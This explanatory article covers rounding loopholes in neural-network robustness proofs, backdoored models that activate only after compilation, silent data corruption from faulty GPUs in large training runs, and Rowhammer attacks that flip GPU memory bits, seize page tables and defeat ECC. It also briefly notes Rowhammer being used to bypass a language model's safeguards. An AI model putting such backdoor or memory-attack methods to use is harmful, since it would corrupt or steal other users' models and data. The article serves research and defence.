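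On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters, and the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Earlier work that Manino and colleagues cite found that such tools could not prove two matrix multiplication programs equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10. Verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic can handle some networks with over a million neurons.

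It is much cheaper to add a margin for rounding. Jia and Rinard warn against simply guessing one, such as proving robustness for an ε of 0.1 and claiming it for 0.09999, because an attacker can design a network whose rounding errors are larger. Murray instead calculates a limit E on the effect of rounding for each network and requires

m > L × ε + E

In the earlier example, where m is 2 and L × ε is 1.5, the input still passes if E is 0.1 but fails if E is 0.6. Murray's verifier rejected every false proof he had found, but it also rejects some inputs on which the network is robust. The table gives the share of test inputs that pass. For the last column, Murray ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure its rounding errors more closely.

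| Data set | Ignoring rounding | With rounding margin | With margin and measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters, 62 classes) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters, 47 classes) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
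| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Each input takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. The networks are small, with five to twelve hidden layers of at most 1,024 neurons, and all run in fp32. In fp16 the verifier passes nothing. The reason is that the worst-case error in a sum of n numbers is roughly

n × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in fp32 and 2⁻¹¹ in fp16. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so n × u is about 0.0002 in fp32 and 1.5 in fp16. In fp16, the possible error therefore exceeds the total size of the numbers being added. In bf16, where u is 2⁻⁸, the possible error equals the total size when 256 numbers are added. Accelerators usually add bf16 products in fp32, which makes the real errors much smaller, but a proof for a large language model would still have to cover sums of thousands of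 terms in every layer.

Murray's guarantee also assumes that the machine rounds every operation separately by the standard rules. TensorFlow's usual fp32 mode breaks one of these rules by turning extremely small numbers into zero, so Murray ran the networks in a simple single-threaded program. He extended the theory to cover modes that do this, but a computer has not checked that part of the proof. Szász reports that the Szeged group has built two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that allow for changes in the order of addition and can detect the group's backdoors. In February 2026 the group was still preparing this work for publication.

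Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem by limiting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are coarse enough, rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes the numerical error completely, whatever the order of additions. The verifier's calculations then match the running network's exactly. The developer must train the network for this format, and researchers have studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

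### Comparing versions and testing the final file

None of these proofs is available for a large language model, so its users must rely on tests. One option is differential testing, which compares the outputs of the original and compiled models on the same inputs. This takes little more compute than running the model twice and works for any model that fits on the hardware, but it is hard to decide what counts as agreement.

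Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards for whether a compiled model matches the original. The strictest requires identical output scores for every possible input. All three compilers failed it on every ordinary model tested, so enforcing it would rule out normal compilation. The second requires the same decision for every possible input, which nobody can test exhaustively. The third requires the same decision on a sample of inputs, and every compiler passed it on 100 random test images. If two versions agree on 100 random inputs, they probably disagree on fewer than about 3% of similar inputs. But that estimate doesn't apply to inputs containing a backdoor trigger, because they aren't random. The backdoored models agreed with their compiled versions on at least 99.9% of clean test images, so a larger sample would not have exposed them.

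A proof that the compiler preserves a model's meaning would be stronger. But existing methods cover a limited set of transformations and check for logical errors, whereas the backdoor depends on rounding that the compiler's designers accept. Training the model further before compilation reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to between 5% and 24% on three models, which is still above the rate for clean models. This training also requires labelled data and GPU time.

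Comparing a model's answers before and after conversion is even less useful for quantization, because a harmless conversion also changes some answers. Users can instead repeat their safety tests on the quantized file, which should reveal whether the model now often writes insecure code, provided the tests cover that. This can also work for the largest models, but someone who offers nine GGUF versions has to run the tests nine times, and again after each new conversion.

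Repeating the tests will not find a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know. A detector might find signs of one in the compiled file, but Chen and colleagues ran their four detectors only on the models before compilation. Compiled programs usually lack the functions that calculate gradients, which some detectors need. Clifford and colleagues conclude that defenders can reliably detect some backdoors only at the stage where an attacker inserts them. They recommend keeping a verifiable record of where the data, model design, compiler and hardware specification came from.

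## Defective GPUs in large training runs

A correct program from a trustworthy compiler can still give wrong results if the chip that runs it is defective. Some defective chips crash or report an error, so operators can remove them quickly. Others return wrong numbers without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. Any one GPU is unlikely to do this, but a large language model may train on 10,000 or more GPUs for months. The GPUs constantly exchange results, so one defective chip can affect the whole model.

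Some of the most detailed evidence comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Its engineers and their university colleagues presented two studies in July 2026 at OSDI, a computer systems conference. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the company's clusters. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a detector that ran alongside training for 35 million GPU-hours.

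### Twenty-three defective GPUs

Tests before deployment found 25% of the defects in the first study. Another 25% appeared in the first two months of use, another 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% around one year after deployment. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more of them over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that wear was the cause. Heavy computation puts electrical stress on the circuits, which gradually changes their resistance until they make arithmetic errors.

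These dates are when engineers first noticed an error, but some GPUs may have been defective long before then. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the computation that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others only about once in 100 million attempts.

The errors first appeared in many kernels, including matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation. Four GPUs failed at matrix multiplication, and the researchers tested these in several number formats. Three gave wrong results in fp32, three in 64-bit arithmetic, and two in TF32 and 8-bit integers. None failed in bf16 or fp16. A plausible reason is that circuits for high-precision arithmetic have more transistors that can fail.

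Four chips are too few to show that bf16 is safe, and Lei and colleagues found a GPU that failed in this format. The wrong numbers appeared in a regular pattern, mostly in groups of four neighbouring entries. The researchers traced the errors to the matrix unit in one small part of the chip. The ordinary arithmetic circuits beside it gave correct results for the same inputs.

ECC missed the arithmetic faults because it protects data in memory, not calculations. The number of ECC errors on the 23 GPUs was unrelated to their faults, and their temperatures, clock speeds and status registers looked the same as those of healthy GPUs. ECC can also miss memory faults. In one of Lei and colleagues' cases, a single bit of a stored number changed between the forward and backward passes without triggering an alarm.

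### Ten runs from one checkpoint

Engineers monitor training mainly through the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. The loss should fall gradually, but a software bug or unstable settings can make it spike. When it spiked in one ByteDance run, engineers started again from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The loss spiked again in the second run, but the third and fourth went normally. It then spiked in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps from the first two. An ordinary coding mistake would tend to cause spikes at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. They stopped training and took the affected machines offline to look for a defective GPU.

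Defective hardware can also cause crashes that look like programming mistakes. In another case, the training program divided each token's number by the size of the vocabulary and kept the remainder, which should always be a valid token number. A GPU returned a wrong remainder, and the next operation crashed when it used that number to look up a vector past the end of the table of token vectors. The error message pointed to the lookup, where the code was correct. Engineers often spent days or weeks looking for software bugs before they considered the hardware.

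Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a similar problem at Meta. In a model with 2 trillion parameters, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers found the faulty server by working out which machine held those parameters.

### How often it happens

Lei and colleagues' detector found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. The average rate was therefore

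35 million GPU-hours / 18 incidents ≈ 1.9 million GPU-hours per incident

At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days. The rate fell as engineers removed the faulty GPUs. There were 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second, so the interval for 10,000 GPUs grew from about six days to about 15.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier estimates from Google and Meta, which the table compares with the 2026 figures. The last column is calculated from the others. For Meta's 2026 figure, the calculation also uses the average of 2.3 interruptions of any kind per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight GPUs per server.

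| Company and date of report | Accelerators | Reported rate | GPU-hours per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini), 2023 | not stated | one event every week or two | unknown |
| Meta (Llama 3), 2024 | 16,000 | 6 interruptions in 54 days | 3.5 million |
| Meta, 2026 | about 32,000 | 37 interruptions, from 7 servers | about 1.5 million |
| ByteDance, 2026 | about 10,000 | 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours | 1.9 million |

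The rates are similar, but the companies counted different things. Meta counted interruptions to training, and its 2026 category also includes other numerical failures such as NaN values. At ByteDance, only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. If Meta's hardware behaves similarly, its Llama 3 figure may leave out most of the corruption in that run.

Meta wrote in July 2025 that silent data corruption occurs at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with about one per million for the older problem of random bit flips. ByteDance's 13 faulty GPUs would be a similar share if they all came from one cluster of about 10,000 GPUs.

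### Replaying one batch on two halves of the cluster

SDCHunter, a system by Zheng and colleagues, starts when engineers see something suspicious, such as a loss spike. It relies on large training runs keeping several copies of the model, each on its own group of GPUs. Normally the copies process different data and then combine their gradients.

SDCHunter returns to the latest checkpoint and divides the groups into two halves, which process identical data. Within each group, the model's layers form a chain of stages on different GPUs. The system computes a short fingerprint of the numbers that pass from one stage to the next. Healthy halves produce identical fingerprints, so a mismatch reveals a fault. If it isn't clear which half is wrong, spare machines run the same data a third time and SDCHunter accepts the majority result. Engineers then remove the suspect group. This phase replays fewer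 than 100 steps and lets training resume within an hour.

To find the individual GPU, the suspect group and a healthy group repeat the step that went wrong offline, and SDCHunter fingerprints every intermediate result, layer by layer. The first difference between the two groups' fingerprints identifies the faulty kernel and GPU. Engineers then repeat that computation many times to confirm the fault, which takes up to another hour.

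The comparison works only if healthy GPUs always produce the same bits. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of additions during ordinary training, including those that combine results from different GPUs. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. Thinking Machines lost much more speed when it made inference deterministic, probably because batch sizes change constantly on an inference server but not in a training run.

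Fingerprinting the output of every kernel across the cluster would find faults more directly, but it makes training almost eight times slower. It can also hide faults. Two defective GPUs made fewer errors under heavy monitoring, much as the compiler bug in Claude could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools.

SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper. It detected 91% of artificially inserted faults. That is a fairer measure than the 100% they report for confirmed cases, because a defective GPU that SDCHunter missed would probably not have been confirmed.

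### Checking a matrix product with a sum

A system that waits for a loss spike will miss corruption that causes none. Lei and colleagues' Aegis instead checks calculations while the model trains. One of its methods uses a property of matrix multiplication. If C = AB, and **1** is a column of ones, then

C·**1** = A(B·**1**)

Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each row. The left side adds up the rows of the finished product. The right side adds up the rows of B first and then multiplies by A, which gives the same totals by a different route. For example:

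A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = AB = [19 22; 43 50]

The semicolons separate the rows. The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these gives the same totals:

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

Now suppose a defective GPU returns 54 instead of 50 in the bottom right corner. The second row of C adds up to 97, but the check gives 93, so there is an error of 4 in that row. The same check on columns gives 62 and 72, but the columns of C add up to 62 and 76, so the error must be in the second row and second column. For n × n matrices, the multiplication takes about n³ steps and the check only about n², so the check adds little work when n is in the thousands. It misses errors that cancel, such as +4 and −4 in the same row when only the rows are checked.

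### Why low precision causes false alarms

Any difference between the two totals is an error when the numbers are whole, but floating-point rounding also causes differences, so the check needs a threshold. In bf16, numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so storing a result near 50 can change it by up to 0.125. Across a row of 4,096 such results, these rounding errors would typically add up to about 4.6. An error of 4 from a defective GPU would be indistinguishable from rounding, and a threshold low enough to catch it would cause constant false alarms on healthy GPUs.

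Aegis avoids most of this noise by adding up the fp32 results before the GPU rounds them to bf16. Near 50, adjacent fp32 numbers are about four millionths apart. In one test, the researchers inserted errors about as large as normal fp32 rounding noise. Checks on the fp32 values caught 98% of them, while checks on the rounded bf16 values caught none. The bf16 checks caught 19% of errors ten times that size, and caught all errors only at 10,000 times that size.

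The threshold doubles after a suspicious result and falls again when results return to normal. Aegis also saves a small part of each suspicious calculation and repeats it while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs. It reports a fault only if the repeated result has different bits, so rounding noise alone cannot cause a report, though it can waste some time.

Ma and colleagues earlier found matrix checks unreliable on defective machines. Lei and colleagues attribute this to rounding noise, but Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao suspect that the faults were outside the matrix units, where the checks could not detect them (*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, 2026). ByteDance's results fit both explanations, since its matrix checks worked only with fp32 sums and several of its faults were in non-matrix operations.

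Aegis therefore has a second method, which found 12 of the 18 incidents. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them in the backward pass. Aegis compares fingerprints of the two versions, which should match exactly. The comparison requires no threshold and also covers operations such as normalisation. The matrix checks and related warnings found the other six incidents.

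The 0.86% overhead is for applying the matrix checks to only a sample of calculations. Running all the checks every time slowed training by up to 2.6%. Other tests later found one defective GPU that Aegis had missed, whose errors occurred in a part of the model Aegis didn't monitor. Aegis also detected a software bug in which the training framework read invalid data and a kernel wrote outside its allocated memory.

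### How many defective GPUs do standard tests find?

Operators usually look for defective GPUs by running test programs from the manufacturer or synthetic workloads such as long series of matrix multiplications. According to Zheng and colleagues, these methods miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. In their tests on GPUs that SDCHunter had confirmed as defective, the manufacturer's tools found 30%, the stress test GPU-Burn found 20%, and PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors, found 37.5%.

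Lei and colleagues cite *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) as reporting that NVIDIA's EUD test suite finds about 70% of defective GPUs. But in their own experiment on eight machines with known faults, the manufacturer's tests found only two (25%).

Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to earlier screening. All eight machines had passed strict tests before they joined the training cluster. Suppose a delivery includes 100 defective GPUs and a test suite finds 70 of them. The operator removes those and deploys the other 30. If engineers later rerun the suite on those 30, it will probably detect few of them, so its recall can be 70% on new hardware but much lower on hardware in use.

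This may also explain much of Zheng and colleagues' result, since most of the defects they found appeared after deployment. GPUs also wear out, and even a perfect test cannot find a fault that develops a year later. If a GPU fails only occasionally, a test can miss the fault by chance. After a memory fault and a reboot, one of ByteDance's GPUs passed every offline test, but the same fault returned a month later.

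The recall figures also depend on how investigators learn which GPUs are defective. If they rely mainly on the test suite, they may never find out about the GPUs it misses, and its recall will look too high. SDCHunter adds GPUs that fail only on real training data, which lowers the measured recall of the standard tests. The studies may also have used different test suites, but this is unclear because Lei and colleagues don't name the manufacturer of their eight machines.

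Operators can partly compensate by repeating tests. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance and runs much shorter tests alongside normal work.

### What real faults do to a model

Ma and colleagues, from Amazon and Harvard, obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and ran identical training on both. The compiler fixed the order of operations, so any difference in the results came from the hardware.

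On the worst server, about 3% of the numbers in the output of the attention layers were wrong, while three servers made no errors in that test. The effect on a single training step was small, with an error in the gradient of at most 5.1% of the gradient's size.

Over a longer period of pre-training, the loss was almost identical on faulty and healthy servers, but the models' weights steadily drifted apart. Training on the same data in a different order also leads to different weights, so this drift does not prove that the models were worse. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models from faulty servers did about as well as the one from a healthy server. But on one server, the loss spiked near the end of training on CosmosQA, and the final model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% on healthy hardware. When spikes came earlier, training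 recovered.

*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025), a follow-up study of 12 faulty servers, suggests that the harm from faulty hardware depends heavily on training settings. The study varied the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. At a moderate rate, the worst server's final loss was only 0.17% higher than on healthy hardware. A rate ten times higher gave the best result on healthy hardware, but five faulty servers did noticeably worse, and training broke down completely on one server. Training was most vulnerable in its early stage. When training at the same high rate started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, the worst server's loss was only 0.05% higher.

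Model size also affected whether faults appeared. One server made no errors on the standard model but produced NaN values on a model with wider layers. Skipping the steps with NaN values did not keep the run from failing.

### Errors that fade and errors that last

Defective machines are scarce, and researchers cannot choose when or where they fail. Several studies in 2026 therefore inserted artificial errors into training. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of NVIDIA's H100 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. It reproduced these patterns in 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 models, with one simulated faulty GPU among 16.

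In 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the setup, the final model predicted text about as well as one trained without faults. The table shows what happened in the other runs of the smaller model.

| Number format | Finished, but quality changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bf16 | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Of the three formats, 8-bit training crashed most often but rarely produced a damaged model without warning. Errors in up to 1% of steps did not measurably affect how well the model predicted text in any format, but errors in 5% or more did. Some larger models that predicted text normally still did slightly worse on language tests.

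Altenbernd and colleagues flipped individual bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on a single GPU. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Errors in the forward pass mostly caused brief disturbances, while those in the backward pass did more damage because they corrupted the gradients and therefore the weight updates.

Most training programs limit such damage by gradient clipping. If the gradient is larger than a set limit, the program shrinks it:

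clipped gradient = gradient × limit / size of gradient

Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient whose size exceeds a limit, prevented the worst failures. But if one corrupted number makes the size infinite, the scaling factor (the limit divided by the size) is zero, and the program discards the whole gradient. In a large run, that would waste a step's work on every GPU. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the gradients of the weights did little harm, partly because they averaged the gradients over 16 GPUs, which dilutes finite errors. Averaging would not dilute an infinite error, however.

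In Altenbernd and colleagues' longer experiments, faults began about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the models were only as good as fault-free models had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The researchers then monitored the size of weight updates for sudden changes and repeated any suspicious step. This removed the damage and slowed training by about 1%.

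In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied which errors last by inserting errors into different parts of two small models and measuring both the largest change in the loss and the change that remained at the end. In the forward pass, the worst lasting damage came from errors in queries and keys, which determine how much the model attends to each earlier token. These errors hardly affected the loss at first, so a loss monitor would miss them. Errors in the values, which carry the information taken from those tokens, and in the feed-forward layers caused larger spikes that mostly faded.

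In the backward pass, the damage depended more on the size of the gradient than on the location of the error. Small numbers have many zeros among their exponent bits. Flipping one of these zeros to a one makes the number larger, by a factor of 256 for one of the bits in bf16, while flipping a one to a zero makes it smaller. Xia and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which made the gradients larger, so a bit flip was more likely to shrink them than to enlarge them. Afterwards they divided the gradients by 2¹⁵. Together with checks on the forward pass, this kept two models close to normal under heavy faults that made unprotected training fail.

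These experiments used models with at most 1.3 billion parameters and far more frequent errors than most real clusters would have. The types of error may also be unrealistic. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit at a time, and Xia and colleagues flipped four random bits in each affected number. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in a GPU's individual logic gates, found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Some faults instead turned the result into zero, infinity or NaN.

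### Corruption during inference

Much less is known about how often defective chips corrupt deployed models' answers. Errors during inference do not change the stored weights, but a defective GPU can keep giving wrong results to new users until someone removes it. Meta warns that such errors can affect thousands of users and bypass rules on privacy or integrity, but does not report how often this happens.

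Most of the evidence comes from fault injection. Altenbernd and colleagues cite earlier work in which random bit flips considerably reduced the quality of language models' output, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. These experiments show what an error can do once it occurs, but not how many answers such errors affect in practice.

Detection is also harder in some ways. An inference server has no training loss to watch and no backward pass, so operators cannot use the comparison that found most of ByteDance's incidents. Checks on matrix products would still work. Operators could also record the normal range of each neuron's output and look for unusual values. Meta describes this method as costly but suggests applying it to a sample of requests. It might miss errors as small as those of one ByteDance GPU, which were below 0.001.

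## Bit flips induced in GPU memory by an attacker

An attacker can deliberately flip bits in the memory of a GPU that works normally by exploiting a weakness of memory chips called Rowhammer. The attacker's program reads its own data very quickly from one part of the chip, which flips bits in neighbouring data that the program never accesses.

### How Rowhammer works

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. Opening a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it, and their cells lose some charge. Charge also leaks away over time, so the chip refreshes every row at least about 30 times a second. If a program opens one row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a nearby cell may lose enough charge to flip its bit.

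Researchers first described the effect in 2014, in ordinary computer memory. It has become easier to cause as manufacturers have packed memory cells more closely. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites the minimum number of row openings needed to flip a bit as about 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for DDR4, and 4,800 for a low-power version of DDR4. On NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, the researchers typically needed about 11,000. Memory makers have added a defence that looks for frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

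The attacker needs permission to run programs on the GPU, but not administrator rights. Cloud customers who take turns on one GPU have this permission, and so does any program that the owner of a workstation downloads and runs. Someone who can only send prompts to a model does not have it. To damage another customer's data, the attacker also has to find vulnerable memory cells and get the data stored in them.

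### Eight flips on one card

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an A6000. GPUs seemed harder to attack than CPUs because GPU memory takes about four times as long to respond, which limits how often a simple program can open a row, and because NVIDIA does not publish how addresses correspond to rows. The researchers worked out the layout from differences in access time and used the GPU's many parallel threads to open rows faster. They found eight bits they could flip in four of the card's 384 memory banks.

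In tests on five image classifiers, a single bit flip lowered accuracy by between 56% and 80%. These figures are almost certainly percentage points. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, measured the undamaged models' accuracy at 57% to 80%, so the worst flips reduced accuracy to almost zero. TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack* also describes a fall from 80% to 1%.

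The flips that did this damage hit the top exponent bit of a weight in fp16. This format stores its five-bit exponent with 15 added, so 0.5, which is 2⁻¹, has a stored exponent of 14:

before: 01110 = 14, and 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5

after: 11110 = 30, and 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768

Flipping the top exponent bit of an fp16 weight from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 would become about 1,311 and dominate the sums that use it. In bf16, the same flip would turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

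The direction of the flips also helps the attacker. In one test by Hu and colleagues, 347 of 379 flips on an A6000 turned a 0 into a 1. Flipping a weight's top exponent bit usually requires that change, because the bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights of a typical network.

The Toronto group told NVIDIA about the attack in January 2025. According to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a reposted news report, NVIDIA published an advisory on 9 July that recommended turning on ECC, which can repair single flips like these. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reported at the time that the researchers warned attacks with more flips might overwhelm ECC.

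### Corrupting the page tables

By April 2026, three research teams had used Rowhammer to take control of a GPU's memory rather than just damage a model's weights. Their attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, all corrupt the records that prevent programs from accessing each other's memory.

Each program on a GPU has its own set of addresses, which a page table translates into physical locations. Each entry in the table contains the number of a physical page. NVIDIA's GPUs keep their page tables in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits. If an entry refers to page 1,000, flipping the bit worth 4,096 makes it refer to page 5,096. If the attacker has arranged for that page to hold another of their own page tables, they can edit that table like ordinary data and make its entries point anywhere, which gives them access to the whole memory without any more flips.

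Only some flips are usable, because the flipped bit must be in the right part of a page table entry. Hu and colleagues could use 9.2% of the flips they found. The driver normally stores page tables far from ordinary programs' data, so each team had to find a way to make it place page tables in vulnerable rows.

Only some of the attacks work when the computer's IOMMU is on. The IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can access.

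| Attack | Cards with flips | What the attacker gained | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Access to all GPU memory and all main memory | Off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Access to all GPU memory and main memory, and administrator rights | Off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Access to all GPU memory, and administrator rights | On |

The IOMMU does not protect the GPU's own memory, so turning it on would not keep an attacker away from the weights and prompts stored there. It is also often off; Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) write in *GPUThor* that this is a common default on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux.

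GDDRHammer took 63 seconds on average to flip a bit and reach main memory. Hu and colleagues also tested 25 cards, and flipped bits on 16 of 17 A6000s but on none of the eight cards from NVIDIA's newer Ada generation. The A6000 used in the GPUHammer experiment was therefore not unusual. Even among cards of the same model, the number of flips ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues corrupted the page directory, which records where the page tables are. One flip there can make the GPU use a forged page table instead of a real one. Tom's Hardware reports 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a common gaming card, and 202 on an A6000.

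Once the GPUBreach attack gave them access to all GPU memory, Lin and colleagues copied the weights of a language model and secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library. They also changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, the library that PyTorch uses for matrix multiplication. This reduced the accuracy of all five image classifiers to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, while their running time changed by less than 7%. The weights stayed the same, so comparing them with the original file would not have revealed the attack.

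Anyone who checks a model's answers would notice such a collapse, but bit flips can also have subtler effects. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that used Rowhammer on a GPU to bypass a language model's safeguards.

### Why GPUBreach needed bugs in the driver

A GPU's page table can also refer to main memory, because the GPU and CPU exchange data directly. If the IOMMU is off, an attacker who controls the page table can therefore change anything in main memory, including the operating-system kernel's record of which programs have administrator rights. The attacker can then gain those rights without exploiting another bug.

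With the IOMMU on, the GPU can reach only the areas of memory assigned to it, such as the buffers through which it sends messages to its driver. Normally only trusted parts of the GPU write to these buffers, but an attacker who controls the page tables can too. This access does not by itself give the attacker control of the computer. However, the driver runs with full privileges, and Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where it used values from the GPU without checking them.

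In one of the bugs, the driver reads a message's length from the message itself and copies the message into a space with room for 16 blocks without checking that it fits. A longer message overwrites the driver's data beyond that space, including addresses that the driver later writes to. The attacker can use this to change a chosen location in the operating-system kernel and give their program administrator rights. In a post quoted by The Hacker News (2026), co-author Gururaj Saileshwar described these flaws as "memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver".

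The attacker still needs to know where certain data is in the operating-system kernel, which Lin and colleagues assume the attacker can find out by other known methods. The driver bugs do not depend on the GPU model. Exploiting them worked on a range of driver versions, and also on a laptop GPU and an L4 server GPU, although the researchers had to simulate the bit flips on those two GPUs because Rowhammer produced none.

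NVIDIA could fix these bugs by having the driver check every value from the GPU. That would block this route to administrator rights, but the attacker would keep access to the GPU's memory.

### How ECC works and fails

GPUHammer and the three page-table attacks all assume that ECC is off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that only certain combinations of bits are valid. In the type that NVIDIA uses on these cards, valid combinations should differ from each other in at least four places. The simplest code with this property stores each bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If the memory originally held 0000, flips have these effects:

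| Flipped bits | Memory now holds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | ECC restores 0000, the nearest valid combination |
| Two | 0011 | ECC reports an error, because 0000 and 1111 are equally near |
| Three | 0111 | ECC "repairs" it to 1111, which is wrong |

With three flips, ECC itself flips the fourth bit and records a successful repair.

Practical codes need far fewer extra bits. NVIDIA does not publish its method, but Lin and colleagues concluded from the errors in the GPUThor experiments that the A6000 uses 8 extra bits for every 128 bits of data. A code needs at least 9 extra bits to correct any one flipped bit and detect any two in a 128-bit block, so the real design probably differs in some detail.

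Error-correcting code (ECC) takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on an A6000, and Hu and colleagues cite slowdowns of 3% to 10%. Because of this overhead, ECC is off by default on these cards. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC off by default.

### An attack that gets past ECC

GPUThor, which the Toronto group published in August 2026, opens the rows next to its target up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. With ECC off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. GPUHammer had produced 16 per gigabyte on its A6000. Taking control of an A6000's memory took about a minute with GPUThor and almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method.

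When flips are this common, several can fall within the same 128 bits. Lin and colleagues tested four banks on each card and found a total of 387 double flips and two triple flips. The A5000 had 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. These counts also come from tests with ECC off, so they only estimate what ECC would have to handle.

The researchers could test ECC only on their own A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud company that did not let customers enable ECC. With ECC on, they recorded 94 errors that it detected but could not correct, and one triple bit flip that it silently miscorrected.

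An error that ECC cannot repair stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The attack caused about one such error an hour. If a cloud server takes 18 minutes to recover, the attacker could keep it out of service for about five and a half hours a day. The GPU replaces each damaged row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. The attack caused nine errors in one bank in less than 18 hours, and the A6000 then marked itself as defective. Lin and colleagues point out that dishonest owners could use the attack to get warranty replacements.

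The triple flip changed a page-table entry without causing a crash, so the researchers could continue with the GPUBreach attack and gain administrator rights even with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were also useful to an attacker. Programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds after ECC detects an error, and the attacker's program needs less than one millisecond to change main memory through the corrupted page table. The researchers obtained administrator rights this way only with the IOMMU off, because 10 milliseconds is very little time for the longer attack on the driver.

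Both methods took about four days to prepare on the same card and less than two minutes to carry out. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that GPUThor gains administrator rights on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the researchers showed this only on the A6000. The evidence that it can defeat ECC and the IOMMU together is a single triple flip on one card.

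### Which GPUs are vulnerable

In these studies, researchers have produced bit flips on four workstation GPU models and one gaming model, all from NVIDIA's Ampere generation and all with GDDR6 memory. Cloud companies rent out some of these cards for AI work, but the largest AI models usually run on data-centre GPUs such as the H100, which use HBM, a different type of memory.

GPUThor produced no flips on several other GPUs, including the L4, the L40, the A10 and the A30, which has HBM, but the researchers tested only one gigabyte of memory on each. The memory may be resistant, or its defences may require a different attack. HBM can be vulnerable, since earlier laboratory tests cited in the GPUHammer paper produced flips in an older version, HBM2, after about 20,000 row openings.

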